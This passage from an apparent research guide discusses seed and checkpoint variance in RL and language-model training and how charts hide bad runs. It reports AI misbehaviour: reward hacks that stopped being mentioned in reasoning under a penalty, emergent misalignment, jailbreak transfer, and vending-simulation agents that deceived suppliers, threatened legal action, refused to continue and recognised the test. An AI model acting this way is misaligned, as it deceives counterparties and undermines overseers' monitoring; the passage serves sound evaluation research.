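Runs with similar averages can have different weak spots. For example, if run A always fails on prompts 1 to 10 out of 100 and run B always fails on prompts 6 to 15, each run has ten failing prompts, but only five are the same.

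| | Prompts 1–5 | Prompts 6–10 | Prompts 11–15 | Prompts 16–100 | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | fails | fails | refuses | refuses | 10% |
| Run B | refuses | fails | fails | refuses | 10% |

A plot of each run's overall failure rate would show two lines on top of each other. Someone who tested only run A would also miss five prompts that work on run B.

Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that were most effective at making one model fail and tried them on other models. A model from another pretraining run on the same data failed on them only about 7% less often than the first model did, so most of what a tester learns from one run still applies to another.

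The ranking of attacks carried over less well. Part of the test set used 91 general methods of disguising a harmful request. The same method worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A developer who blocks the most effective attack on one model may therefore leave a more effective one unblocked on another.

Averages from single models were also unreliable. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the recipe that looked safer was actually less safe 23.4% of the time, judging by the average of all six models per recipe. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. Using three pretraining runs reduced this error to 2.0 points.

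The study's main weakness is that it used another AI model to judge the responses, and that model often missed refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which fell to 28% after a correction based on an audit. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar responses, it could have made related models look more alike than they were. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses by hand without knowing which model had written them. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same pretraining run than between models from different runs, compared with 0.203 higher with the judge's labels. The interval for the hand-labelled difference is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excludes zero.

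It is also unclear how well the result holds for much larger models. Chang and colleagues found similar gaps in models with 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, and with a second set of safety data. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a frontier model, because developers seldom pretrain one twice.

### The same seed can give a different model

Chang and colleagues tested whether each seed gives a model its own weak spots. They repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the data were the same. If the seed determined the weak spots, the new models should have matched the original almost perfectly.

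The correlation was 0.844, close to the 0.814 for models with different seeds and well below the 0.985 for models that actually came from the same pretraining run. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no measurable difference.

Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Over a long training run, these differences can grow, much as small errors in the starting state do in a weather forecast. Changing the seed is a convenient way to get a different run, but runs with the same seed can also differ, so recording the seed doesn't guarantee that anyone can recreate the model.

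This problem also occurs outside language models. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which studies a method for stopping agents from exploiting flaws in their reward, warns that the standard software can give different results even with fixed seeds.

### Steady scores after reinforcement learning

Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, usually after pretraining and some supervised training. Published results for these models look much steadier than those for the pendulum, where three runs in ten failed.

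*MLToolBench* (2026) trains a model with 35 billion parameters to do machine-learning work. Three runs of ordinary reinforcement learning with different seeds had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. On tasks unlike those in training, their success rates were 44%, 42% and 43%. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, so the comparison excludes any differences that arise earlier in training.

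*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the success rate was below 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Irpan's explanation suggests why these runs rarely fail completely. A pretrained model gets some answers right from the start, so it has useful examples to learn from, unlike an agent that begins with random movements. But three runs would probably miss a failure that happens one time in ten. The spread between seeds can be larger for a particular kind of failure than for the overall score. In one of the 32-billion-parameter settings in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 17.3% of programs exceeded their resource limits. The standard deviation of that figure between seeds was 1.3 points, more than twice that of the success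 rate.

Even small differences between runs matter when researchers compare small improvements. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes as though repeating a recipe would give the same score. When its researchers repeated one recipe with new seeds, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance, which is the uncertainty that papers usually report, so some of the differences they had been explaining were too small to distinguish from noise.

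### An effect that changed sign

A model's score can be stable even if the rest of its behaviour is not. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to follow a group conversation and decide when to speak. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. This would help people supervise it only if the reasoning affects the decision.

To check, Mendi and Bent altered the reasoning in two ways. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler text changed 40.3%. The difference, 0.126, means that half of the real reasoning preserved the decision more often than filler did. A negative difference would mean the opposite.

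They then trained the model with two kinds of reward, using three seeds for each. One reward was for correct decisions only, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With the first reward, the effect changed sign between seeds. A researcher using only seed 2 would have reported that the real reasoning held the decision in place less well than filler text. Across the three runs, the effect varied by 0.18, over three times the difference between the two rewards' means. Mendi and Bent conclude that they cannot tell the two rewards apart. They also conclude that researchers should treat the training run, not the test question, as the unit of comparison.

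All six results were individually statistically significant, including the negative one (p = 0.0015). The test measured how certain the result was for one particular model, so it could not show what another seed would produce.

This is a problem for a common argument for using one seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a post-training guide for practitioners, accepts a single seed if the variation within the trial is small enough to bound the error, though it warns that on a noisy measure one seed is "a hope, not a bound". Its example of an acceptable case is a measurement that hardly changed between prompts or between settings for how randomly the model picks its words. That stability is good evidence that the measurement is precise, but Mendi and Bent's seed 2 also gave a precise measurement, and it pointed the opposite way from the other two seeds.

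### Misaligned behaviour across seeds

Emergent misalignment is one of the few dangerous behaviours that researchers have compared across seeds. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers about wanting to kill people.

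*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with two seeds each. For each seed, one copy of the model was fine-tuned on insecure code and another on secure code. The secure-code copy served as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and another AI model scored the results from 0 to 10. Given a sentence about being betrayed by a friend, one secure-code copy wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described a murder.

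The table shows how much worse the insecure-code copy scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
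| Seven other models | 4 to 120 billion | not significant | not significant |

Schreiber and Goldstein would have found emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models if they had used only the first seed, and in five if they had used only the second. The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at training step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

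However, the asterisks exaggerate the contrast. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points worse with the first seed, which was not significant, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse, a significant difference. Significance depends on the spread of individual scores as well as the average difference. The three models with one asterisk may have been somewhat misaligned in both runs, but two seeds are too few to tell.

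Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some evidence that runs differ less than this suggests. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better in general, and found no clear case. The largest differences between runs also shrank as they asked the models more questions, so part of the apparent variation was measurement noise. But they varied the schedule, not the seed, and used only one model and one dataset.

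*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because it used a single seed for each of its 104 combinations of eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. It measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in quite different ways. Chang and colleagues' prompts showed a similar pattern, but in this study the models and data differed as well as the chance events of training.

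For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same seed. They argue that any difference between the two models cannot come from randomness in training. This goes too far, because the models start the same but begin to diverge as soon as the answers differ, and another seed might have produced a larger or smaller difference. Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, since the comparison models showed almost no misalignment, but it could still explain why one combination looks more deceptive than another.

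Using several seeds doesn't help readers much if a paper publishes only the average result. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and generally reports the mean. A mean misalignment rate of 10% could come from three models at 10% each, or from two at 2% and one at 26%. Plotting each model as a separate dot would distinguish these cases without any extra runs.

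### Failing to learn and learning something dangerous

Most of the evidence about seeds concerns agents that fail to learn, including nearly all the large studies with a hundred runs per setting, such as Tanaka and Mahmood's. An agent that leaves a simulated pendulum hanging still does no harm, and its low score makes the failure obvious.

There is much less evidence about dangerous behaviour. Chang and colleagues studied 75 pretraining runs, but they measured whether models answer requests they should refuse. Schreiber and Goldstein measured harmful tendencies that appear without any such request, but had only two seeds per model. Mendi and Bent's result concerns whether people can trust a model's stated reasoning, which matters for supervision but doesn't measure bad behaviour.

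The 30% failure rate on the pendulum is not a good estimate of how often training produces a dangerous agent, because the two problems have different causes and one may even make the other less likely. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that agents trained with one version of the method never exploited their reward, but warns that they may have learned too little to do anything, since an agent that fails at everything "has no opportunity to hack". Most of the paper's pilot results also come from a single seed.

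With more training or a luckier seed, the same method might produce an agent capable enough to cheat. On a chart of return, that agent's line could be near the top, while the faint lines at the bottom show agents that learned nothing.

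## Which checkpoints and which measurements must be plotted for a bad run to show?

An engineer can plot every run and still miss a disaster that happened between two measurements or that the measured quantity does not capture.

### A collapse between two tests

Suppose an engineer trains an agent for a million steps and tests it every 10,000. The agent normally scores 900, but it scores 0 from step 43,000 to step 45,000.

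| Training steps | Actual score | Tests every 10,000 steps | Tests every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 42,000 | 900 | no test | 900 |
| 43,000 | 0 | no test | 0 |
| 44,000 | 0 | no test | 0 |
| 45,000 | 900 | no test | 900 |
| 50,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The tests at 40,000 and 50,000 steps both give 900, and the plotting software joins them with a flat line.

If a collapse lasts d steps and the tests are Δ steps apart, the chance that a test falls within it is d/Δ, or 1 if d is larger than Δ. Here the chance is 2,000/10,000, or 20%. If ten runs each have one such collapse at unrelated times, two of the ten lines will show it on average, and there is an 11% chance that none will. To be sure of catching a collapse this short, the engineer has to test at least every 2,000 steps.

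The formula assumes that the timing of collapses is unrelated to the timing of tests. If the training tasks repeat every 10,000 steps, and the agent always fails 3,000 steps into the cycle, tests at multiples of 10,000 will miss all hundred failures. Varying the gap between tests at random avoids this problem. Chan and colleagues argue that the frequency of testing does not bias most of their reliability measures, except when there are cyclical patterns like this one. They also warn against comparing drawdown, the fall from the best score so far, between experiments that test at different frequencies.

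Frequent testing takes a lot of computation. *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019) tested simulated robots every 1,000 steps of a million-step run, with 100 rollouts each time, for a total of 100,000 rollouts per run. Each rollout can last 1,000 steps, so testing could take a hundred times as many simulated steps as training.

Their charts show why someone might do this. They have a faint line for each of five seeds and a dark line for the mean. On a task where the robot balances a pole, TD3 produced agents with the perfect score of 1,000, then replaced them with much worse ones. Each point averages 100 rollouts, so the drops are unlikely to be bad luck in testing.

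Tessler and colleagues also left their lines unsmoothed, which was unusual. Researchers often make a chart easier to read by replacing each point with the average of the last N tests. In the example above, with tests every 1,000 steps, two tests in a row score 0, so the lowest point on the smoothed line is 900 × (1 − 2/N) for N of 2 or more.

| Tests averaged | Lowest point on the line | Length of the dip, in tests |
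|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 540 | 6 |
| 10 | 720 | 11 |
| 20 | 810 | 21 |
| 100 | 882 | 101 |

Smoothing over a window of 100 tests turns a total failure into a long 2% dip. Averaging likewise made the five storms shallower and wider.

Many engineers already have a training log, which has far smaller gaps than a series of tests because a reinforcement learning agent collects returns throughout training. Keeping the worst return from each stretch of the log takes almost no extra effort. However, agents often try random actions during training, so some of the bad returns will come from those actions.

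### One update away from failure

Many agents are much closer to failure than the odds of stopping training during a short collapse suggest. Those odds are only 0.2% for a 2,000-step collapse in a million steps, if the agent recovers and training stops at an unrelated moment.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, tested how a single update affects an agent's return. An update is one small change to the model's weights, calculated from a batch of the agent's experience. They took 600 agents from the training of simulated robots, using three algorithms, 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. They made 1,000 versions of each agent, each with one update from a different random batch, and ran each version once from the same starting position. The simulator and the agents' choices involved no chance, so any difference in return came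 from the update.

To measure the failures, they used what they call the left-tail probability:

LTP = P(0 ≤ R < ½ × mode(R)),

where R is the return after the update and the mode is the most common return. It is the share of versions that did less than half as well as usual. For many agents this share was above zero, and it ranged up to roughly 10%. Agents with the same mean return could have very different tails. For example, one agent controlling Hopper, the one-legged robot, had an upright and stable gait. Another with a similar return had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to fail.

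Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing versions of the same agent. In nearly all pairs, both versions collected reward at the same rate until the failing one suddenly made a misstep. A two-legged walker fell over, which ended the rollout. HalfCheetah got stuck, though it sometimes recovered.

For two of the algorithms, the ten checkpoints were 100,000 training steps apart. If each checkpoint had an independent 10% chance of being a failing version of the agent, 35% of runs would show ten healthy points. A checkpoint is therefore better treated as one draw from a range of possible agents than as the settled result of training so far.

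There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025) explain that if the updates do not shrink over time, ordinary training generally settles into a distribution of weights instead of a single point. Their extreme example has two possible updates: one always sets the weights to x, and the other always sets them to y. The weights jump between x and y forever, and the final model depends only on which update came last. Real updates are much gentler, and engineers often shrink them towards the end of training, which helps the model settle.

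An engineer could plot the alternative versions of one agent in a separate spaghetti plot to show how fragile the agent is, but this takes a lot of computing. *Moments Matter* (2026), a follow-up to this work, describes estimating the distribution directly as computationally demanding in high-dimensional settings and proposes an alternative.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) uses only 64 altered copies of each agent and measures how large the alterations must be before half the copies can no longer do the task. By this measure, agents trained with evolution strategies, which improve a model by trying random variations, were 2.2 to 5.7 times more robust than agents trained with PPO, depending on the chosen thresholds. The measure counts only checkpoints that could do the task before being altered, which excludes 27% of PPO's checkpoints on the last five tasks.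 Excluding them is reasonable for measuring the robustness of working agents, but someone looking for bad runs would want to see them first.

### Reporting only the final or best checkpoint

Suppose a paper reports the final scores of ten runs, and nine are 900 and one is 0. Two kinds of failure could produce these scores. Perhaps one run in ten fails permanently, or perhaps every run fails a tenth of the time and one happened to stop during a failure. In the first case, the engineer can discard the bad run and keep the other nine. In the second, all ten agents are at risk if they continue to learn. Plotting the full learning curves would distinguish the two cases, provided the tests were frequent enough.

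Reporting only each run's best checkpoint hides more failures. A run that scores 0 at 99 checkpoints and 900 at one has the same best score as a run that scores 900 at all 100. The best score is also partly luck. If a hundred checkpoints are equally good and each test has a standard error of 10 points, the highest result will be about 25 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh rollouts removes this bias.

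Still, reporting one checkpoint is fair if the developer will release that checkpoint and never train it again, because its users have little reason to care how the others behaved. Rahn and colleagues argue only against deploying the last agent simply because it is the last. They suggest some further tuning, and they tested a procedure that rejects any update that noticeably worsens the worst results of the alternative versions. After forty updates, this procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary training had.

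Published scores for language models depend on the checkpoint too. After OpenAI raised some of its published scores for its Astra model, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the evaluation run and the scaffold (the software around the model). That range describes average scores, and the worst answers could vary much more.

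### The same reward, but fewer refusals

Even with frequent tests, a growing danger may not show on a chart of reward. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained language model with one billion parameters. They trained each copy on a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety material. Each copy trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of words), about 1% of the amount used in the earlier training. All six then had the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, following instructions and general ability.

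The next stage, also identical for all six, taught the models to prefer better answers over worse ones. As a side effect, they refused fewer harmful requests. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell for two of the copies on three sets of harmful prompts, averaged over three seeds.

| Prompts | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
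| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The other four copies were protected little or no better than the web-text copy. Lu and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding the two copies in the table for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the web-text copy again lost far more of its refusals. In spaghetti plots of these runs, the two lines would stay together throughout for reward but move apart for refusals.

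The experiment shows that two models can match on the usual tests, and then on reward, while one becomes noticeably less safe. It does not show that neighbouring checkpoints of an ordinary run differ this much, because Lu and colleagues deliberately gave the copies different text. The effect also almost disappeared when the last stretch of training was a tiny fraction of the earlier training, as it would be in a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

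### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

A measure that sounds relevant to safety can still fail to show a bad run. Developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward through unintended shortcuts. They might naturally plot how often the reasoning mentions such shortcuts.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. In the first two rows of the table, 100 is the starting level.

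| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning does not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

A plot of only the first row would have shown a 61% improvement, although features of the solutions suggest that hacking increased by 26%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned hacks would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to about 801. So the count of hacking-related terms exaggerated even the decline in openly mentioned hacks.

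In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, and Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The evidence is limited because the run was small and not part of any production model. Repeating it with other seeds would show how much the result varies, but if the penalty has the same effect every time, a spaghetti plot of these mentions would only show more falling lines.

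A better measure would show that hacking had increased, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes looking for the cause by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### The average inside each point

Each point on a line usually combines many rollouts or prompts. Suppose an engineer tests two checkpoints of a warehouse robot with 100 rollouts each and records the hardest impact in each rollout, in newtons.

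| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 850 | 900 |
| Hardest impact in each rollout | 40 N in all 100 | 20 N in 99, 2,020 N in one |
| Mean of the hardest impacts | 40 N | 40 N |
| Worst impact | 40 N | 2,020 N |

Checkpoint B has a higher return than checkpoint A and the same mean impact, so B would look better on a chart of these two averages. Only the worst impact shows that B hit something fifty times as hard as A ever did. Drawing a separate line for every seed would not reveal that hit if the lines still plotted these averages.

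This also affects methods meant to make training safer. Tessler and colleagues replaced the current agent only when they had 80% to 90% confidence that a new one had a better mean return, usually after ten rollouts of each. This check protects against agents that are worse on average, but it could easily let B replace A.

Language model results are usually averaged over prompts. A harmful-answer rate of 2% on 1,000 prompts could mean that every prompt produces a harmful answer one time in fifty, or that 20 prompts always do and the rest never do. Chang and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates can fail on different prompts. Lu and colleagues' average difference of 8.2 points combines a difference of 3.3 points on one set of prompts with 16.2 on another.

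### Recording the worst value

The engineer should choose a measure of harm based on what the agent does, such as the force of an impact or the number of files it deletes without permission. The Argon case is a good reason not to rely on what the agent writes about itself. At each checkpoint of every run, the engineer records the mean and the worst value of that measure. Two charts side by side work well, one for the mean and one for the worst value, with each run in the same colour in both. A third chart can show the return. For ten runs with a hundred checkpoints each, the mean and worst values come to only 2,000 numbers.

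Unlike the mean, the worst value tends to get worse as rollouts are added, because each one is another chance for something to go wrong. Every checkpoint therefore needs the same number of rollouts. Otherwise a run may look dangerous only because it had more of them. The lines should also stay unsmoothed, since a moving average would shrink the spikes that the chart is meant to show.

Small samples can also exaggerate the worst value when it is a rate. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the engineer collects 20 answers to each. By chance alone, the worst prompt will usually appear to fail 25% or 30% of the time. Collecting fresh answers to the worst prompts shows which of them are really worse than the others.

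Scoring mistakes also affect a chart of worst values more than they affect the mean. If an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and each checkpoint produces a thousand answers, about 63% of checkpoints will have at least one false alarm. The mean would hardly change, but the chart of worst values would be full of spikes. The engineer should save the full record of the rollout or answer behind each worst value, so that someone can check whether anything harmful happened.

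## What do repeated rollouts of one trained agent show?

A chart with one line per rollout can show which of a trained agent's attempts scored badly. If the agent is a language model, researchers usually have to read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and the actions it took, to find out what it did in those attempts.

### Five attempts at running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models a simulated vending machine business to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, and tells a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A rollout ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, which is cash plus the value of unsold stock. Each decision is easy, but it is hard to keep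 making sensible ones for months.

The study covered nine models, with five rollouts each, and one human, who played once. Newer models have long since outperformed these, but few later papers show their rollouts in as much detail.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 |
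| Human (one attempt) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 |

On average, Sonnet more than quadrupled its money. Backlund and Petersson also made spaghetti plots for Sonnet and o3-mini, with a grey line for each rollout and a dashed line for the mean. Sonnet's net worth grew in only three of its five rollouts, while o3-mini's grew in four. Sonnet's five results add up to about $11,090. One was $476 and another was no higher than the starting $500, so the three successful rollouts must have averaged at least $3,370. Someone who wanted a model to run a shop reliably might reasonably have preferred o3-mini, despite its much lower mean.

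Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five rollouts failed within days without selling anything, but one success raised the mean to $571.85, which looks like a small profit. For this model, the paper's chart shows only the mean and a band of one standard deviation, so readers can learn about the four failures only from the text.

The lines also have different lengths, because the limit applies to messages, not days. This makes the mean harder to interpret. Suppose four rollouts each stand at $3,000 and a fifth ends at $476. The mean that day is about $2,495. If the chart then leaves out the finished rollout, the mean jumps to $3,000 the next day without any sales. On a spaghetti plot, readers would see one line stop.

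### Behind the flat lines

Sonnet's shortest rollout lasted about 18 simulated days and the agent sold almost nothing, so the rollout's line is short and nearly flat. The transcript shows that a supplier had emailed an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date. The goods had not arrived yet, so it got an error, which it could have resolved by waiting a few hours.

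Instead, the agent searched for emergency contacts, wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and announced that the business was closing. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime, though the emails were simulated and never reached the FBI. It then refused to continue, saying the business was dead.

In one message, the agent put its remaining funds at $476. This matches Sonnet's lowest net worth, so the shortest rollout was probably also the worst. But an agent that did nothing for twelve days would also have $476 left, and its line would look much the same.

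Other models' transcripts contain equally different stories behind poor sales.

| Model | Sales | What happened in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, worst rollout | Stopped | The agent typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them worked |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Almost none | The agent threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had in fact arrived, with deadlines shrinking from 30 days to one second |
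| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stopped, then resumed | The agent gave up, wrote a story about itself, noticed the date on an old email and started selling again |

Most failures began with the same mistake about deliveries. Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up. Across models, the average day memory filled was only weakly correlated with the average day sales stopped (0.167).

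The spaghetti plot is still a good guide to which transcripts to read. Backlund and Petersson examined the best, worst and shortest rollouts, a sensible selection when the transcripts run to millions of words. But the plot can reveal bad behaviour only if that behaviour affects the score.

### Higher balances and deceived suppliers

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test's successor, which lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money balance at the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra averages $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182 on the leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company. The rules have changed too much to compare these scores directly with those from 2025, but current models can clearly keep a business going.

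Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three newer models, with six rollouts each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

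An agent can increase its profits by cheating its suppliers, so the most dishonest rollout could easily have the highest line. An engineer who read only the transcripts behind the lowest lines would miss that rollout.

A low score can be misleading too. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, ranked only 12th on this test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a post by Andon Labs, the model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. If suspicion caused the small orders, the score may not show how well the model would run a real business.

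*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) sets a harder task, in which an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above $1 million, and every model tested did worse than a simple program that follows fixed rules.

Chen and colleagues' main results chart shows only the best of each model's three rollouts. A model that went bankrupt half the time would have a seven in eight chance of surviving at least one of three rollouts, so this kind of chart would usually make it look solvent. They also plot all three rollouts for every model, and these plots show that even the strongest models don't consistently make a profit.

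| Test | Rollouts per model | Main chart | Also published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson | 5 | Mean with a band of one standard deviation | Individual lines for two models; transcript excerpts |
| Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, Andon Labs | 5 | Average | A ± figure for each average |
| Vending-Bench 2, September 2026, Andon Labs | 6 | Average | An account of the deception |
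| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | 3 | Best rollout | Individual lines for every model; records of all actions |

In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and a cash reserve, then lost all its customers midway through the simulation. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout. Both finished above $1 million in their best rollouts, so a chart of cash alone could hide that Opus 4.8's company had no customers left.

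### Measuring how far rollouts agree

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose several measures of consistency, each from 0 to 1. Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and the overall score is the average across tasks. With five attempts per task, the possible scores are as follows.

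| Successes out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. One failure in five attempts reduces the score sharply. But an agent that fails one time in a hundred has a 95% chance of succeeding all five times, and would then also get a perfect score.

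Two rollouts can reach the same result through different actions, so Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions. They compare how often each type of action occurs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical. They compare the order of the actions by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. For each measure, consistency is 1 minus the average over all pairs of rollouts.

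Suppose a customer-service agent handles the same refund request five times.

| Step | Rollouts 1 to 4 | Rollout 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the booking | Find the booking |
| 2 | Check the customer's identity | Pay the refund |
| 3 | Pay the refund | Check the customer's identity |
| 4 | Send a confirmation | Send a confirmation |

If the customer is genuine, all five rollouts succeed, so outcome consistency is 1. The mixture of actions is also identical, so that score is 1 too. The only difference is that rollout 5 takes the actions in another order. Turning its sequence into any of the others takes two substitutions out of four steps, a distance of 0.5. Four of the ten pairs include rollout 5, so the average distance is 0.2 and the consistency of the order is 0.8. Rollout 5 paid the refund before checking who was asking, which could be a serious problem with a dishonest customer. But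 a harmless swap, such as sending the confirmation before paying the refund, would also give 0.8.

Another measure captures how much the use of resources such as time and money varies across rollouts. It divides each resource's standard deviation by its mean, averages these ratios, and calculates exp(−average). If four rollouts cost $1 each and one costs $6, the mean and the standard deviation are both $2, so the score for cost alone is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

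Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five attempts at each. They turned off random word sampling where they could, but rollouts still differed because rounding and server load can change a model's calculations slightly. All the models had low outcome consistency. They were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

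Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. This is a good reason, but their separate safety score has a similar problem. It is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

An agent with severe violations (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule for banks that would deny a reliability certificate to any agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, however good its average performance.

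High consistency is also no comfort if the agent consistently does something harmful.

### Replaying an incident

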